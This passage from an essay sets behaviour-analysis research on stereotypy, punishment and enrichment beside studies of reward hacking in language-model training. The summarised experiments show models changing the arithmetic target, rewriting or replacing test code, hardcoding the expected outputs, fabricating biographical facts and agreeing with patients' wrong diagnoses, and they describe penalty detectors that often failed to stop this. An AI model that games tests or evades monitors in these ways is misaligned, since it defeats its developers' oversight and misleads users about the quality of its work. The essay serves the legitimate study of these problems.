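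During training, the model earns its reward mainly by passing the test. A separate score, which isn't used in training, records whether the answer solves the original problem. Khalifa and colleagues count an answer as a hack if it passes the test without solving the problem. One model that couldn't make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 worked out that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 is 175 and changed the target to 175. Another rewrote the test to accept any answer.

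Khalifa and colleagues first put eight fairly small open models straight into reinforcement learning without closing this loophole. Only two learned to exploit it, and the other six got better at the arithmetic.

Developers often train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues collected answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and followed the common practice of keeping those that passed the test. But o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and these hacks pass the test too. They made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 answers kept, or fewer than 200.

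Models that had imitated these answers still hacked very little at first. Once reinforcement learning began, several learned to hack within 100 updates, although Llama-3.1-8B never did. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the six models that had resisted the loophole, ended up hacking in 96% of its answers. It almost always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered hacking without any examples, always changed the target. The examples apparently taught a particular way to hack as well as making hacking more likely.

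Khalifa and colleagues then tried to prevent this outcome in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The earliest intervention was to remove every hack from the examples before the model imitated them. During reinforcement learning, they tried subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a hack, and they tried prompting the model not to edit the test.

| Intervention | When it applied | Hacking | Problems actually solved |
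|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hacks from the examples | Before imitation | Near zero throughout | About 78%, the best result |
| Penalties | During reinforcement learning | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Milder prompt | During reinforcement learning | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Stricter prompt | During reinforcement learning | Below 20% | Fell to zero |

Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed, also nearly eliminated hacking once that permission was removed. But the share of problems solved fell early on and only partly recovered. The stricter prompt shows why counting hacks isn't enough, since a model can avoid hacking entirely without solving any problems.

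The hacking also spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models short programming problems from HumanEval, showed them a few of the tests, and had another model judge which of the passing solutions cheated. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 3% of its passing solutions. Afterward it cheated in 38%, now mostly by hardcoding the answers that the visible tests expected. For example, when asked for a function that finds the largest divisor of n smaller than n, it wrote one that always returned 1.

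As the penalty in the arithmetic task increased, the rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on harder problems from LeetCode. Khalifa and colleagues don't report these figures for the filter, so we don't know whether prevention did better on these benchmarks too.

On the arithmetic task, prevention clearly worked better than later correction. But the filter only removed the bad examples, and the model could still have edited the test at any time. The same model had also ignored the loophole when it was trained without the imitation stage. The result therefore shows that the bad examples caused its hacking, but not that clean examples would protect a model that discovers the exploit for itself, as two of the eight did. To stop such a model, developers would have to close the loophole. Khalifa and colleagues recommend making the test read-only, but one of those two models,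 Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, always changed the target instead, so the target would need protection too.

The researchers also applied the corrective penalties and prompts early, during reinforcement learning that began with a model that hacked very little. To test correction of an established habit, they would have to wait until the model was hacking 96% of the time before introducing a penalty. By that point, about 72% of groups of eight attempts (0.96⁸) would consist entirely of hacks. All eight attempts in each of these groups would get the same reduced reward, so updating on them would leave the policy unchanged.

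The two methods also require different amounts of checking. Developers who filter the examples check each one for correctness once, while those who apply a penalty have to detect tampering in every attempt. Detection is easy in this task because every hack requires an edit that developers can find by comparing files. But developers who can do that could also grade every answer with the original test and numbers, and then hacks would earn no reward.

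### Learning in training and learning all the time

A neuroscientist who has spent 20 years training rats and mice has written an essay on what AI developers might borrow from operant conditioning. Its first recommendation is to train early, because newly weaned rats learn arbitrary discriminations faster and more reliably than adult rats. The essay suggests giving a language model feedback on its conduct as soon as it does anything recognizably good or bad, and repeating this throughout training.

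Whether this carries over depends on why young animals learn better. Their neural circuits may still be relatively unused, which has a rough counterpart in a network early in training. The neuroscientist leans toward another explanation, that mammals evolved to be especially adaptable while their parents are around to teach them. Language models have no comparable evolutionary history. The filtered examples in *Countdown-Code* suggest that what a model learns before reinforcement learning matters a great deal, but the model was trained on them after its original training on text, not near the start of it.

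Early intervention can also end too soon. In *Early-life enrichment in American mink (Neogale vison)*, young mink had a changing supply of objects to play with and then spent a year in standard housing. As adults, they showed as much stereotypy as mink without the early enrichment. Enrichment may have to last through the period when stereotypy develops.

One of the essay's examples is a dog whose owners have taught it not to steal from the dinner table. One Thanksgiving, with nobody home, it eats the whole turkey. This single large reward may undo years of training, and the owners have to start again.

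The original version of the essay assumed that language models face the same danger, because they keep changing in response to their users. The author corrected this after readers commented, since developers usually stop updating a model's parameters when they release it. Unlike the dog, which learns from every theft, a released coding model that rewrites some tests does not learn from its user accepting the work. It remains exactly as likely to do it again in the same situation.

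An owner therefore has to guard the counter for the dog's whole life, while developers need to guard the grader only during training to keep an exploit from being reinforced. Barriers after release instead keep a model from using exploits it has already learned. Because its parameters are fixed, a released model also can't unlearn an exploit by failing at it.

There are two qualifications. Within a single task, a model can read that a trick worked and try it again, and if it keeps notes between tasks, the trick may last longer. More importantly, a released model's work may become training data for another model. In *Countdown-Code*, training on fewer than 200 of o4-mini's successful cheats was enough to start other models cheating, even though o4-mini itself had learned nothing from them.

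If models learned continually, they would be in the dog's position, because any task after release could reinforce an exploit, including tasks whose graders the developers had never seen. A user who occasionally accepted faked results would put the model on the kind of intermittent reinforcement schedule that makes behavior persistent in animals.

As a safeguard for this case, the essay proposes making each adjustable parameter the sum of three parts: its value at release, a short-term change that adapts and fades quickly, and a long-term change that adapts and fades slowly. The dog might then learn that it can get away with stealing at today's barbecue without concluding that it can steal at every meal.

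A simple calculation shows what this would and wouldn't prevent. Suppose each successful exploit adds 1 to the short-term part, which halves every day. A week after a single success, less than 0.01 is left. Even if the exploit succeeds every day, the short-term part never exceeds 2, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 2. Now suppose each success adds only 0.01 to the long-term part, which halves every year. With daily successes, that part eventually reaches about 5.3.

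So the scheme would protect a model well against a single rewarded success, but poorly in an environment where the same reward is always available. The author hopes that the fixed part would keep later learning from completely overriding the original training, but it can't if the amount added to it is large enough. Developers would also have to limit the size of the long-term change or keep protecting the graders after release.

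## Can other rewards compete with one the agent supplies itself?

A child who rocks produces the rewarding sensation himself, so a therapist can't withhold it but can offer him more of some other reward instead. The same idea is appealing in machine learning, because a model that earns plenty of reward for honest work has less to gain by tampering with its reward signal.

### Free items, rewarded alternatives and matched sensations

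The simplest method is to give the child attractive items regardless of what he does, which clinicians call *noncontingent reinforcement*. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules* lists versions in which the therapist delivers the items at fixed times, at varying times or continuously. Keeping a shelf of toys within his reach all day is an example of continuous delivery.

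With *differential reinforcement*, the therapist reinforces an alternative behavior, for instance by giving him a bite of food whenever he has played with a toy for ten seconds. Normally she would also withhold the reinforcer for the problem behavior. She can't do that with rocking, so playing has to attract him even though rocking is still reinforced.

Either method can use *matched stimuli*, which are items that produce roughly the sensation she thinks the behavior produces. A boy who mouths his hands might get a rubber ring to chew. An item, matched or not, is a *competing stimulus* if he engages in the behavior less often when he has it.

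Used alone, these methods leave the child free to rock. That matters because, as Breeman and colleagues note, some autistic people say that stereotypy soothes them and object to having it treated.

BiotechHunter's *A Clinical Trial for Self-Injurious Behavior*, a copy of a trial record, gives the usual explanation of why such methods should work, which is that new reinforcers shift some of a person's behavior toward getting them. A formula from animal experiments predicts how much behavior will shift.

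### The matching law

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein described pigeons that could peck either of two keys, each of which produced food at unpredictable intervals. The birds divided their pecks between the keys in about the same proportion as the food they got from them. This is the *matching law*:

B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the amounts of behavior devoted to two activities, and R₁ and R₂ are the rates of reinforcement those activities produce.

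Suppose rocking gives a child 60 reinforcers an hour and everything else in the room gives him 20. The matching law predicts that 60/80, or 75%, of his behavior will be rocking. If a therapist raises the other reinforcers to 120 an hour, the share of rocking falls to 60/180, or a third, even though rocking still gives him 60 reinforcers an hour.

The returns diminish, however. To reduce rocking to 10%, she would have to supply 540 reinforcers an hour, or about one every seven seconds. According to the law, no finite number would eliminate the rocking.

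Nobody can count the sensations that rocking produces, so the figure of 60 is made up. A clinician could instead estimate it from the child's behavior. If he rocks 75% of the time while other things give him 20 reinforcers an hour, the matching law implies that rocking is worth 60 reinforcers an hour. This estimate is circular until she changes the 20 and checks whether the rocking changes as predicted. Reinforcers also differ in size, quality and delay, which extended versions of the law take into account.

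### When the problem behavior still pays

Varying the size, quality and delay of rewards is useful when a therapist can't or won't stop reinforcing a problem behavior. MacNaul, Cividini-Motta and Randall (2024) tested this in *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction* with four children aged 2 to 10. Three misbehaved to get objects and the fourth to escape tasks, and all four learned to ask for what they wanted instead.

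Giving the same reward for asking as for the problem behavior doesn't work. MacNaul and colleagues cite an earlier series by Hagopian and colleagues in which 11 people got the same consequence for both. None reached the usual target of a 90% reduction in the problem behavior, which instead increased by 17.4% on average.

The matching law is little help when every hit and every request produces the same reinforcer. A child who hits 30 times and asks 10 times gets 30 reinforcers for hitting and 10 for asking, which satisfies the equation. Any other split would satisfy it too, and nothing in the arrangement gives him a reason to change.

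MacNaul and colleagues therefore made asking more rewarding than misbehaving. They first gave each child choices, such as a short turn with a toy now or a longer turn later, to find out what mattered most to that child. Dominick, a two-year-old, was most sensitive to delay and least sensitive to how long he could keep an item. In one version of his treatment, both behaviors got him the item after 40 seconds, but he could keep it for 35 seconds if he had asked and only 10 if he had misbehaved. In the other version, he always got the item for 10 seconds, immediately if he had asked and after 40 seconds if he had misbehaved.

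Both versions reduced problem behavior and increased asking in all four children. The comparison favored them, because in the baseline sessions the researchers had arranged reinforcement to favor the problem behavior. The researchers also controlled the reinforcement for both behaviors. A therapist can't delay the sensation of rocking by 40 seconds, so she can only improve the reinforcement for the alternative, which has to compete with a reinforcer that is always immediate.

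### Does the match matter?

In *An Evaluation of the Effects of Matched Stimuli*, Piazza, Adelinis and colleagues (2000) compared matched and unmatched items for three behaviors: dangerous climbing and jumping, saliva manipulation, and hand mouthing. Functional analyses suggested that all three were automatically reinforced. Piazza and colleagues used preference tests to find the best-liked item of each kind, then compared sessions where one or the other was freely available with sessions without any items. They concluded that choosing items to match the sensation the behavior produces may be more effective than choosing them arbitrarily or by preference alone.

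An earlier experiment on pica by Piazza and colleagues hints at why. Matched items competed better with pica than unmatched items that people used about as much, which suggests that matched items do more than keep people busy. They may substitute for the behavior by supplying what people were getting from it.

Later results are less encouraging. Breeman and colleagues cite Haddock and Hagopian's review of 15 articles with 23 participants. Among people with automatically reinforced behavior, 38% of the supposedly matched items competed effectively, compared with 43% of the unmatched ones. Haddock and Hagopian also found that researchers often said little about how they had decided what counted as a match.

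Much of the disagreement may arise because a match is a guess about a sensation that nobody else can feel. Two teams tried to replace the sound of vocal stereotypy, one with singing and the other with toys that make noise, and only the singing worked. The toys were audible too, but the reinforcer may have been the vibration in the throat or the control over pitch. Clinicians can avoid some of this guesswork by trying many items and keeping those that reduce the behavior. According to Haddock and Hagopian, items that compete in such a test usually keep competing during treatment.

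### Helping an alternative to compete

These trials are called competing stimulus assessments. In the basic version, the therapist gives the person one item at a time, with no instructions, and records how much he uses it and how much he engages in the problem behavior. Often no item competes with the problem behavior, in some cases because the person has never learned to use the items.

In an augmented assessment, the therapist adds help step by step. She may put the item back in the participant's hands after ten seconds without play, guide his hands, or block the problem behavior. Breeman and colleagues describe a study by Leif and colleagues in which the therapists didn't need to block the behavior. They put food in the participant's mouth after every ten seconds of continuous play, and later after every 60 seconds, which is hard to keep up outside a clinic.

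Breeman and colleagues used an augmented assessment with three adolescents, and for two of them the items still competed with the behavior at later checks. But some play looks just like stereotypy, and the observers counted rubbing a plush toy as play. If a boy who rubs surfaces switches to rubbing a toy, his score improves even though his movements have hardly changed. The switch may still be useful, because a toy can be put down more easily.

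Frank-Crawford and colleagues applied the method to people with Subtype 3 self-injury, who also restrain themselves, to find items that would replace harmful or inconvenient self-restraint. Four of the five participants completed the assessment. For each of them, at least one item reduced both self-restraint and self-injury by 80% or more without interfering with play.

Such results don't clearly demonstrate competition, because blocking also reduces the reinforcement the problem behavior produces. Breeman and colleagues report that therapists often have to keep blocking during treatment for the competing items to keep working. In matching law terms, the therapist has raised R₂ and lowered R₁ together. Dawson and colleagues likewise combined blocking with competing items and reinforcement of alternative behavior for Gerard, the boy who held his own hands still.

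In a broader 2018 review of treatments for automatically reinforced self-injury, Rooker and colleagues found evidence for a few treatments based on reinforcement and for packages that combined reinforcement with punishment.

### Self-injury that doesn't yield

Alternative reinforcers alone usually fail to reduce Subtype 2 self-injury, which is about as frequent when the person has toys and company as when he is alone. One explanation is that this self-injury produces a much stronger reinforcer. If it were worth 600 reinforcers an hour instead of 60, raising the alternatives from 20 to 120 would lower its share only from 97% to 83%.

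*Bouts, Pauses, and Units of Operant Performance* describes a boy called Jack whose injuries to his head fitted Subtype 1 and whose injuries to his body fitted Subtype 2, so a subtype can't simply be a trait of the person. When he was alone, both kinds came in bouts of five or six responses. He paused for about 98 seconds between bouts directed at his head, but only about 31 seconds between those directed at his body. The shorter pauses would fit a stronger reinforcer for injuring his body, although those movements might also have taken less effort.

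Subtype 2 self-injury is also somewhat sensitive to alternatives. In 2019 Rooker and colleagues unexpectedly saw treatment-resistant self-injury decrease while people worked at a task. In a 2021 follow-up experiment, nine people pressed a switch for food on schedules that produced rapid pressing. Self-injury decreased in all nine and stopped altogether in some of them under certain schedules.

The food may have competed with the sensation, or the pressing may have kept their hands busy. An experimenter could test this by delivering the same amount of food at the same times without requiring presses. If self-injury stayed low, the food alone would be enough, but if it returned, the pressing must have mattered. Neither result would show that the effect lasts beyond a session, as a family would need it to.

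Clinicians can't easily run the experiments that would explain the subtypes, so some researchers use computer models of the subtypes instead. *Applying the evolutionary theory of behavior dynamics* (2023) tests such models and describes the underlying mechanisms as still unclear.

An alternative reinforcer has to remain available to keep working. Best notes in *Evaluating Latency to Relapse with Matched and Unmatched Stimuli* that free items, matched or unmatched, can reduce automatically reinforced behavior, but that researchers hadn't tested ways to stop it from returning once a therapist removes the items or supplies them less often. The matching law gives no reason to expect a lasting effect. If the other reinforcers drop from 120 an hour back to 20, rocking should return to 75%.

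### Enrichment for captive animals

Zoos use alternative rewards on a larger scale. Many captive animals pace, sway or pull out their fur, and keepers respond with *environmental enrichment*, such as puzzles, hidden food and things to climb. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* (Fernandez and Martin, 2022) traces the idea largely to Hal Markowitz, who in the 1970s and 1980s installed machines that rewarded zoo animals for simple responses. Critics objected that the machines and the behavior were unnatural. Zoos later moved toward enrichment that resembles conditions in the wild, such as artificial termite mounds for chimpanzees.

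Swaisgood and Shepherdson (2005) reviewed this research in *Scientific approaches to enrichment and stereotypies in zoo animals* and concluded from a meta-analysis that enrichment reduces stereotypy. How well it works varies a good deal, though. Duncan and Pillay (2025), in *A Metric-Based, Meta-Analytic Appraisal of Environmental Enrichment Efficacy in Captive Primates*, scored primate studies on a common index of efficacy and found that training-based enrichment worked best and that primates living alone benefited most.

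The matching law would predict the benefit to solitary animals. Suppose that pacing supplies 60 reinforcers an hour and enrichment adds 40. If a monkey living alone gets 20 other reinforcers an hour, enrichment reduces pacing's share of its behavior from 75% to 50%. If companions and surroundings already supply 100, the share drops only from 37.5% to 30%. The same calculation suggests that a companion might reduce pacing as much as a puzzle does. But Duncan and Pillay's index combines many kinds of study, and zoos don't assign monkeys to live alone at random.

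People can also easily mistake an object for enrichment because they think an animal ought to like it. Fernandez and Martin recommend experiments in which keepers add and remove the object while measuring the behavior.

### Two models that went back to tampering

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) comes closest to testing competing rewards in a learning system. Wu and Tang trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems. They chose models from late 2024 because developers then didn't yet routinely use reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, so any tampering was likely to have started in the experiment.

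A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test, with no credit for passing only some. The models could also change the code that ran the tests, but nobody told them to. A model could earn the full 3.5 by solving the problem or by successfully tampering with that code. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 16 problems, or 256 in total.

On medium and hard problems, both models went through the same sequence in each of five runs with different random seeds. Many attempts involved tampering from the first step, but most of it failed to raise the score. After about ten steps, the models had largely stopped tampering and were trying to solve the problems. They weren't very good at this, so they earned little reward honestly. From about step 25 they returned to tampering, this time in a way that worked, and it soon dominated.

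By the end, Phi tampered in 99.9% of its attempts on new problems and Llama in 78.9%. Without access to the test code, Phi solved 1.2% of those problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy that had never had access during training. It hadn't forgotten how to program, since it still solved 57.3% of the easier problems in HumanEval. (The copy solved 68.2%.)

The return to tampering looks a little like resurgence, in which a previously reinforced behavior comes back when its replacement is no longer reinforced. But most of the early tampering had failed, so it had not been reinforced. Wu and Tang suggest that the period of honest work taught the models more about what would pass, which made their later tampering more effective. Their results don't settle whether this is right or whether a few early attempts already used the successful method and training gradually made it more common.

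Wu and Tang tested whether the models returned to tampering because honest reward was scarce. They replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi then kept solving problems honestly, but Llama still went back to tampering. Wu and Tang point out that Llama still solved fewer problems than Phi.

Easier problems differ from hard ones in other ways too, so the researchers also limited honest reward directly. They capped the number of correct solutions that could affect each update, testing caps of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 out of 256 attempts on the same problems. In both models, lower caps shortened the honest period and made successful tampering take over sooner. This is good evidence that the amount of honest reward mattered, not just the difficulty of the problems.

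The training method explains part of the effect. As in the earlier example of eight attempts, each attempt's advantage depends on how the rest of its group did, so the update strengthens tampering less when more of the other attempts pass honestly. Suppose that all 16 programs in a group compile and one passes by tampering. If only one of the other 15 passes, the tampering has an advantage of about 2.65. If 14 of them pass, its advantage is about 0.26, a tenth as much. If all 15 pass, it is zero.

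That slows tampering down, but it doesn't show that reward for honest work can outcompete it. Phi may have stayed honest on the easier problems because it rarely found a way to tamper that worked. Developers could check this by showing Phi a few examples of successful tampering before training it on the same problems. Such examples were enough to start one of Khalifa and colleagues' models cheating.

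### Why a model doesn't divide its attempts

If models obeyed the matching law, developers could reduce tampering gradually by making honest work pay more often. The policy-gradient update doesn't lead there. In the one-parameter model from the first section, let p be the probability of tampering. Tampering earns an average reward of r_T, and honest work earns r_H. The average change in θ per attempt is then

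α p(1 − p)(r_T − r_H)

The product p(1 − p) is positive as long as the model sometimes tampers and sometimes works honestly. The direction of the change therefore depends only on which behavior gives the higher average reward. If tampering gives a reward of 1 and honest work gives 0.9 on average, the change is slower than if honest work gives 0.2, but it continues until the model almost always tampers.

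| Average honest reward, if tampering always earns 1 | Share of tampering under the matching law | Where the update leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 53% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | 50% | No consistent direction |

The contrast with animals is partly due to different reinforcement schedules. On Herrnstein's keys, food that became available while the pigeon was elsewhere remained there until it came back, so a quick visit to the poorer key was often worthwhile. But when each peck has a fixed probability of producing food, pigeons also come to peck almost exclusively at the better key. A coding task resembles this second schedule, because an honest solution doesn't become more likely to pass the longer the model goes without trying one. Rocking may resemble it too, since every movement produces its sensation. That could be why toys sometimes eliminate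 a behavior completely, as they did for Zuri, and sometimes barely affect it. But an animal also gets tired or has enough of a reward, and then turns to the alternative.

Developers can make a model split its attempts between tampering and honest work by penalizing it for moving away from an earlier version of itself. In the simplest form of this penalty, the best policy multiplies the earlier odds of tampering by e^((r_T − r_H)/β), where r_T and r_H are the rewards for tampering and honest work, and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the earlier version tampered 1% of the time, and the reward for tampering is 0.8 higher than the reward for honest work. With β at 1, the best policy tampers 2% of the time. With β at 0.2 it tampers 36% of the time, and with β at 0.1, 97%. Under this penalty, raising the honest reward reduces tampering gradually. But the penalty also holds back honest improvement,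 and many developers keep it small. Wu and Tang set its weight at 0.001, which evidently wasn't enough to restrain their models.

Developers also can't prevent tampering by offering a larger reward for honest work. A model that controls its score can set it to the maximum, so honest work that falls short of a perfect score always earns less, as Africa and Ting's proof makes explicit. Developers could reward honest solutions more only if they could tell them from tampered ones, and then they wouldn't need to reward the tampered ones at all.

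Wu and Tang tried an unreliable way to tell tampered attempts from proper ones. They wrote pairs of sentences, one about gaming a measure and the other about doing the job properly, and found a direction in the models' internal activations that separated the two. Tampered attempts tended to score high along this direction. During training, Wu and Tang reduced the reward for attempts that scored above their group's average.

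The result depended heavily on how far they reduced the reward. In the more successful version, a coefficient of 1 takes away between half and all of such an attempt's reward, and Phi still tampered 84.0% of the time. A coefficient of 2 takes away all of it or more, and tampering dropped to 24.9%. Larger coefficients helped little. Phi's honest success on new problems also recovered to 12.0%, not far below the 15.2% of the copy that never had access to the test code. Wu and Tang tried only a few coefficients, but the sharp drop is what one would expect if tampering persists as long as it earns more reward than honest work, even when it earns much less than before.

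## Does punishing the behavior work, and what does it teach?

Punishing a self-reinforced behavior involves a threshold like the one in Wu and Tang's experiment, because the behavior still produces its reinforcer.

### Outweighing a reinforcer that still arrives

When a boy hits himself to get attention, a therapist can withhold the attention, so a punisher has little reinforcement left to outweigh. But an owner who shouts at her dog for stealing a roast can't take back the meal, so the shouting has to outweigh it.

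Suppose that, on some arbitrary scale, the roast is worth 10 to the dog and being shouted at is worth −15. If the owner shouts after every theft, stealing is worth −5 and the dog should stop. If she catches only one theft in three, the shouting averages −5 per theft and stealing is still worth 5. She would then need a punisher worse than −30. But if the dog could reliably earn biscuits worth 4 by lying on a mat, and couldn't do both, a punisher slightly worse than −18 would be enough.

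Nobody can measure these values, and a dog may not average over its thefts in this way, but the example shows why the same punisher can work in one home and fail in another. Spradlin (2002), in *Punishment*, similarly concludes from a large review by Lerman and Vorndran that the effects of punishment vary with the other conditions present. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* points out that even a kiss can be a punisher, since punishers are defined by their effect on behavior.

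A child's rocking is harder to punish than the dog's stealing, because the sensation comes immediately every time the child rocks, while a teacher has to notice the rocking before she can respond.

### Interrupting and redirecting

A therapist can block a movement by putting her hand in front of a man's mouth, but she can't block a sound that way, so Ahearn, Clark and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing and Treating Vocal Stereotypy in Children with Autism*, adapted response blocking. They worked with four children aged 3 to 11 who squealed, babbled, or repeated phrases unrelated to the situation. Their functional analyses suggested that the reinforcer didn't come from other people. One child, Alice, vocalized this way more than 85% of the time on average during a series of sessions alone.

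The procedure is called *response interruption and redirection*. As soon as the child began stereotypy, the teacher said the child's name in a neutral voice, got eye contact and asked easy questions, such as "What color is your shirt?" Alice didn't reliably answer questions, so the teacher asked her to repeat single words instead. The teacher continued until the child had given three correct responses in a row without stereotypy, and then praised the child.

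Ahearn and colleagues introduced the procedure, withdrew it and introduced it again. Vocal stereotypy fell in all four children and came close to zero in two of them the second time. The children's teachers then used the procedure in class. Before treatment, Peter showed vocal stereotypy in 33% and 44% of the checks during two short observations. A month after his teachers started, he showed it in 1% and 4%. Alice and her twin sister Nicki improved too, although Nicki's figures were still 16% and 24%.

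The effects are large, but they took a lot of work. Each session lasted until the child had spent five minutes outside the procedure, and only those five minutes counted. Early sessions often took more than ten minutes, so the teacher spent at least half of that time interrupting. By the end, interruptions took up about a sixth of the session.

Ahearn and colleagues left open whether the procedure worked as extinction, by cutting the sensation short, or as punishment. A child has usually heard and felt the first sound before a teacher can speak, so any extinction would have been partial. MacNaul and Nguyen (2026), in *Response Interruption and Redirection for Stereotypy*, classify the procedure as punishment, citing early evidence that the interruption and the effort reduce stereotypy whatever task the teacher chooses. But like blocking, the procedure could reinforce the behavior if the child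 wants attention.

Three of the children also began to speak more appropriately, asking for tickles or greeting people. Throughout, the teacher had responded to such speech with praise and, where possible, whatever the child had asked for. Ahearn and colleagues suggest that these consequences became more reinforcing once the children were getting less reinforcement from stereotypy. Nicki never spoke appropriately in any session, even though she was more verbally competent than Alice.

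Later research supports this distinction between suppressing one behavior and teaching another. MacNaul and Nguyen reviewed 42 studies with 109 participants, counting each outcome for each participant under each treatment as a separate case. Of the 277 cases, 47% failed the design standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, an American program that assesses education research. Among the cases that passed, 12% provided strong evidence of an effect, 55% provided moderate evidence, and 33% provided none.

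Most of the cases with no evidence concerned outcomes other than stereotypy, such as appropriate speech or playing with toys, while nearly all of the strong cases concerned stereotypy itself. So the procedure reduces stereotypy more reliably than it establishes other behavior in its place. The individual ratings are open to question, though. MacNaul and Nguyen list moderate evidence for an effect on Nicki's appropriate speech, but Ahearn and colleagues observed no such speech.

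### When the punisher leaves

Many owners find that a dog they have scolded for stealing food now steals only when they are out. If the dog can tell the two situations apart, the scolding may have taught it to wait until the owner leaves rather than to stop stealing. Taking food in front of the owner leads to food and shouting, while taking it alone leads only to food.

None of the dog experiments described so far tested whether suppression lasts after punishment stops, but there is good evidence that it can end. In a 1944 experiment, Estes stopped reinforcing a response and also punished it with electric shock. According to *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (Shahan, Sutton and colleagues, 2023), the shock made responding drop faster, but responding increased again when the shock stopped, even though it no longer earned anything. A dog alone with a roast has more reason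 to start again, because taking the roast still earns it food.

In Estes's experiment, responding may have recovered simply because the shock was unpleasant and had stopped. Azrin and Holz suggested in 1966 that the shock also worked as a signal. Since shocks came only when there was no reinforcement, the animals may have taken their absence as a sign that reinforcement was back.

Shahan and colleagues tested this with three groups that received shocks in different phases. All the animals earned reinforcers in the first phase and none in the next three. One group had shocks only in the second phase, so its shocks always coincided with the loss of reinforcement. Only this group showed some evidence that shock was a signal. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* attributes all the other changes to the start or end of the unpleasant shocks themselves.

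Something similar happened without shocks among the children Ahearn and colleagues treated. When the teacher stopped interrupting, Mitch, Alice and Nicki went back to frequent vocal stereotypy, even though she was still sitting in the room. We can't tell from the low classroom figures what the children did when nobody was there to interrupt, because their teachers were using the procedure by then.

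But suppression can continue after the punisher leaves. *An analysis of vocal stereotypy and therapy fading* (2008) describes a treatment that combined free attention, demands that followed stereotypy, and response cost (losing something after the behavior). The therapist then withdrew from the room in gradual steps, and stereotypy stayed low afterward. The gradual change may have made it hard to tell when the treatment no longer applied. A dog whose owner scolds it and then leaves for work can much more easily learn when it won't be scolded.

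Punishment can have other side effects. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* lists escape and avoidance, aggression, and stress and anxiety, though it cites recent research by Fontes and Shahan suggesting that these effects may be less widespread than people have believed. It also mentions an effect on the person who punishes. If the dog drops the roast when its owner shouts, the end of the theft negatively reinforces her shouting, so she may shout more and more often even if the dog doesn't steal any less over the month.

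### Should anyone suppress harmless stereotypy?

Even if punishment works, it may be wrong to use it on a child who is only humming or flapping his hands. MacNaul and Nguyen report that autistic people and their advocates describe stereotypy as a way to regulate emotion, to communicate or to express joy. Critics object that treatment can cast harmless behavior as a disorder and put looking normal ahead of the person's autonomy. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* (Leaf, Cihon and colleagues, 2021) quotes the self-advocate Amy Sequenzia, who considers it wrong to try to "change how an autistic acts, reacts or interacts with the world."

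Behavior analysts' own findings give this objection some support. If a child hums for an hour with nobody responding, he must be getting something from the humming itself. That doesn't prove the humming is good for him, since people also smoke when they are alone, and smoking harms them. But a teacher who punishes the humming either takes away what he gets from it or adds something unpleasant to it.

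The usual reply is that some stereotypy is harmful because it can injure a child, keep him from learning, or keep other children away. Researchers gave a reason of this general kind for 76% of the participants in MacNaul and Nguyen's review. For the other 26, they gave no reason beyond the stereotypy itself. Some of the reasons are also weak. Ahearn and colleagues describe stereotypy that interfered with lessons "or occurred at unacceptable levels outside class," which leaves unclear who found those levels unacceptable.

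Leaf and colleagues, who include autistic people and parents as well as behavior analysts, respond to broader criticisms of the field. They acknowledge that Ivar Lovaas, a pioneer of behavioral treatment for autism, used electric shock in the 1960s, but say that he used it for life-threatening self-injury rather than repetitive behavior, and that shock is now rare. Their correction to the history doesn't justify interrupting a child who is doing no harm.

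Leaf and colleagues are less convincing about masking, the idea that treated children learn to hide their autism without becoming less autistic. They find this claim hard to support because studies of early treatment use standardized, objective measures, such as IQ scores and placement in ordinary classrooms. But a child who was working hard not to rock could still do well on both.

MacNaul and Nguyen reply, more interestingly, that some participants chose the procedure. In one study, all three participants preferred redirection to response blocking. In another, two of three always chose interruption and redirection over a treatment that only reinforced alternative behavior, and over a combination of the two. This is evidence that the procedure isn't unpleasant for everyone, but it comes from six people, and the options they describe don't include being left alone.

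MacNaul and Nguyen conclude that the procedure can be ethical when there is a clear need for it and is hard to justify otherwise. That seems right, because a teacher who can't say what the child loses by humming has no good reason to punish it.

### Penalizing a model

Developers can add a punisher too, by subtracting from the reward whenever a detector flags an attempt as a hack. Like the owner's shouting, the penalty has to outweigh a reward that still arrives. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined how well this works in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in three environments, with ten runs per condition, each using a different random seed.

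| Task | What earned reward | How the model could hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 for passing the tests, plus 0.5 for code that compiles | Replace the function that runs the tests |
| Answering patients' questions | 1 for agreeing with a physician, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Accept the patient's mistaken diagnosis |
| Writing short biographies | Accuracy, quality and detail, with detail counting double | Invent facts |

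Without a detector, the model learned to hack in all three environments, although nobody prompted it to or showed it how. In the biographies, the share of claims that a checker could confirm fell from 23% before training to 11% afterward.

For the programming problems, Wong and colleagues tried two realistic detectors, a small classifier that read the model's internal activations and a larger language model that judged its answers. Although a flagged attempt lost 3 points, the same amount that passing the tests earned, most runs still ended in hacking.

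They compared the realistic detectors with artificial ones, made by reversing some of the correct labels at random. Artificial detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than realistic ones whose accuracy before training was similar or higher. Developers therefore can't judge from accuracy alone how well a detector will work during training, because it also matters whether its mistakes follow a pattern.

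### When a penalty changes what pays

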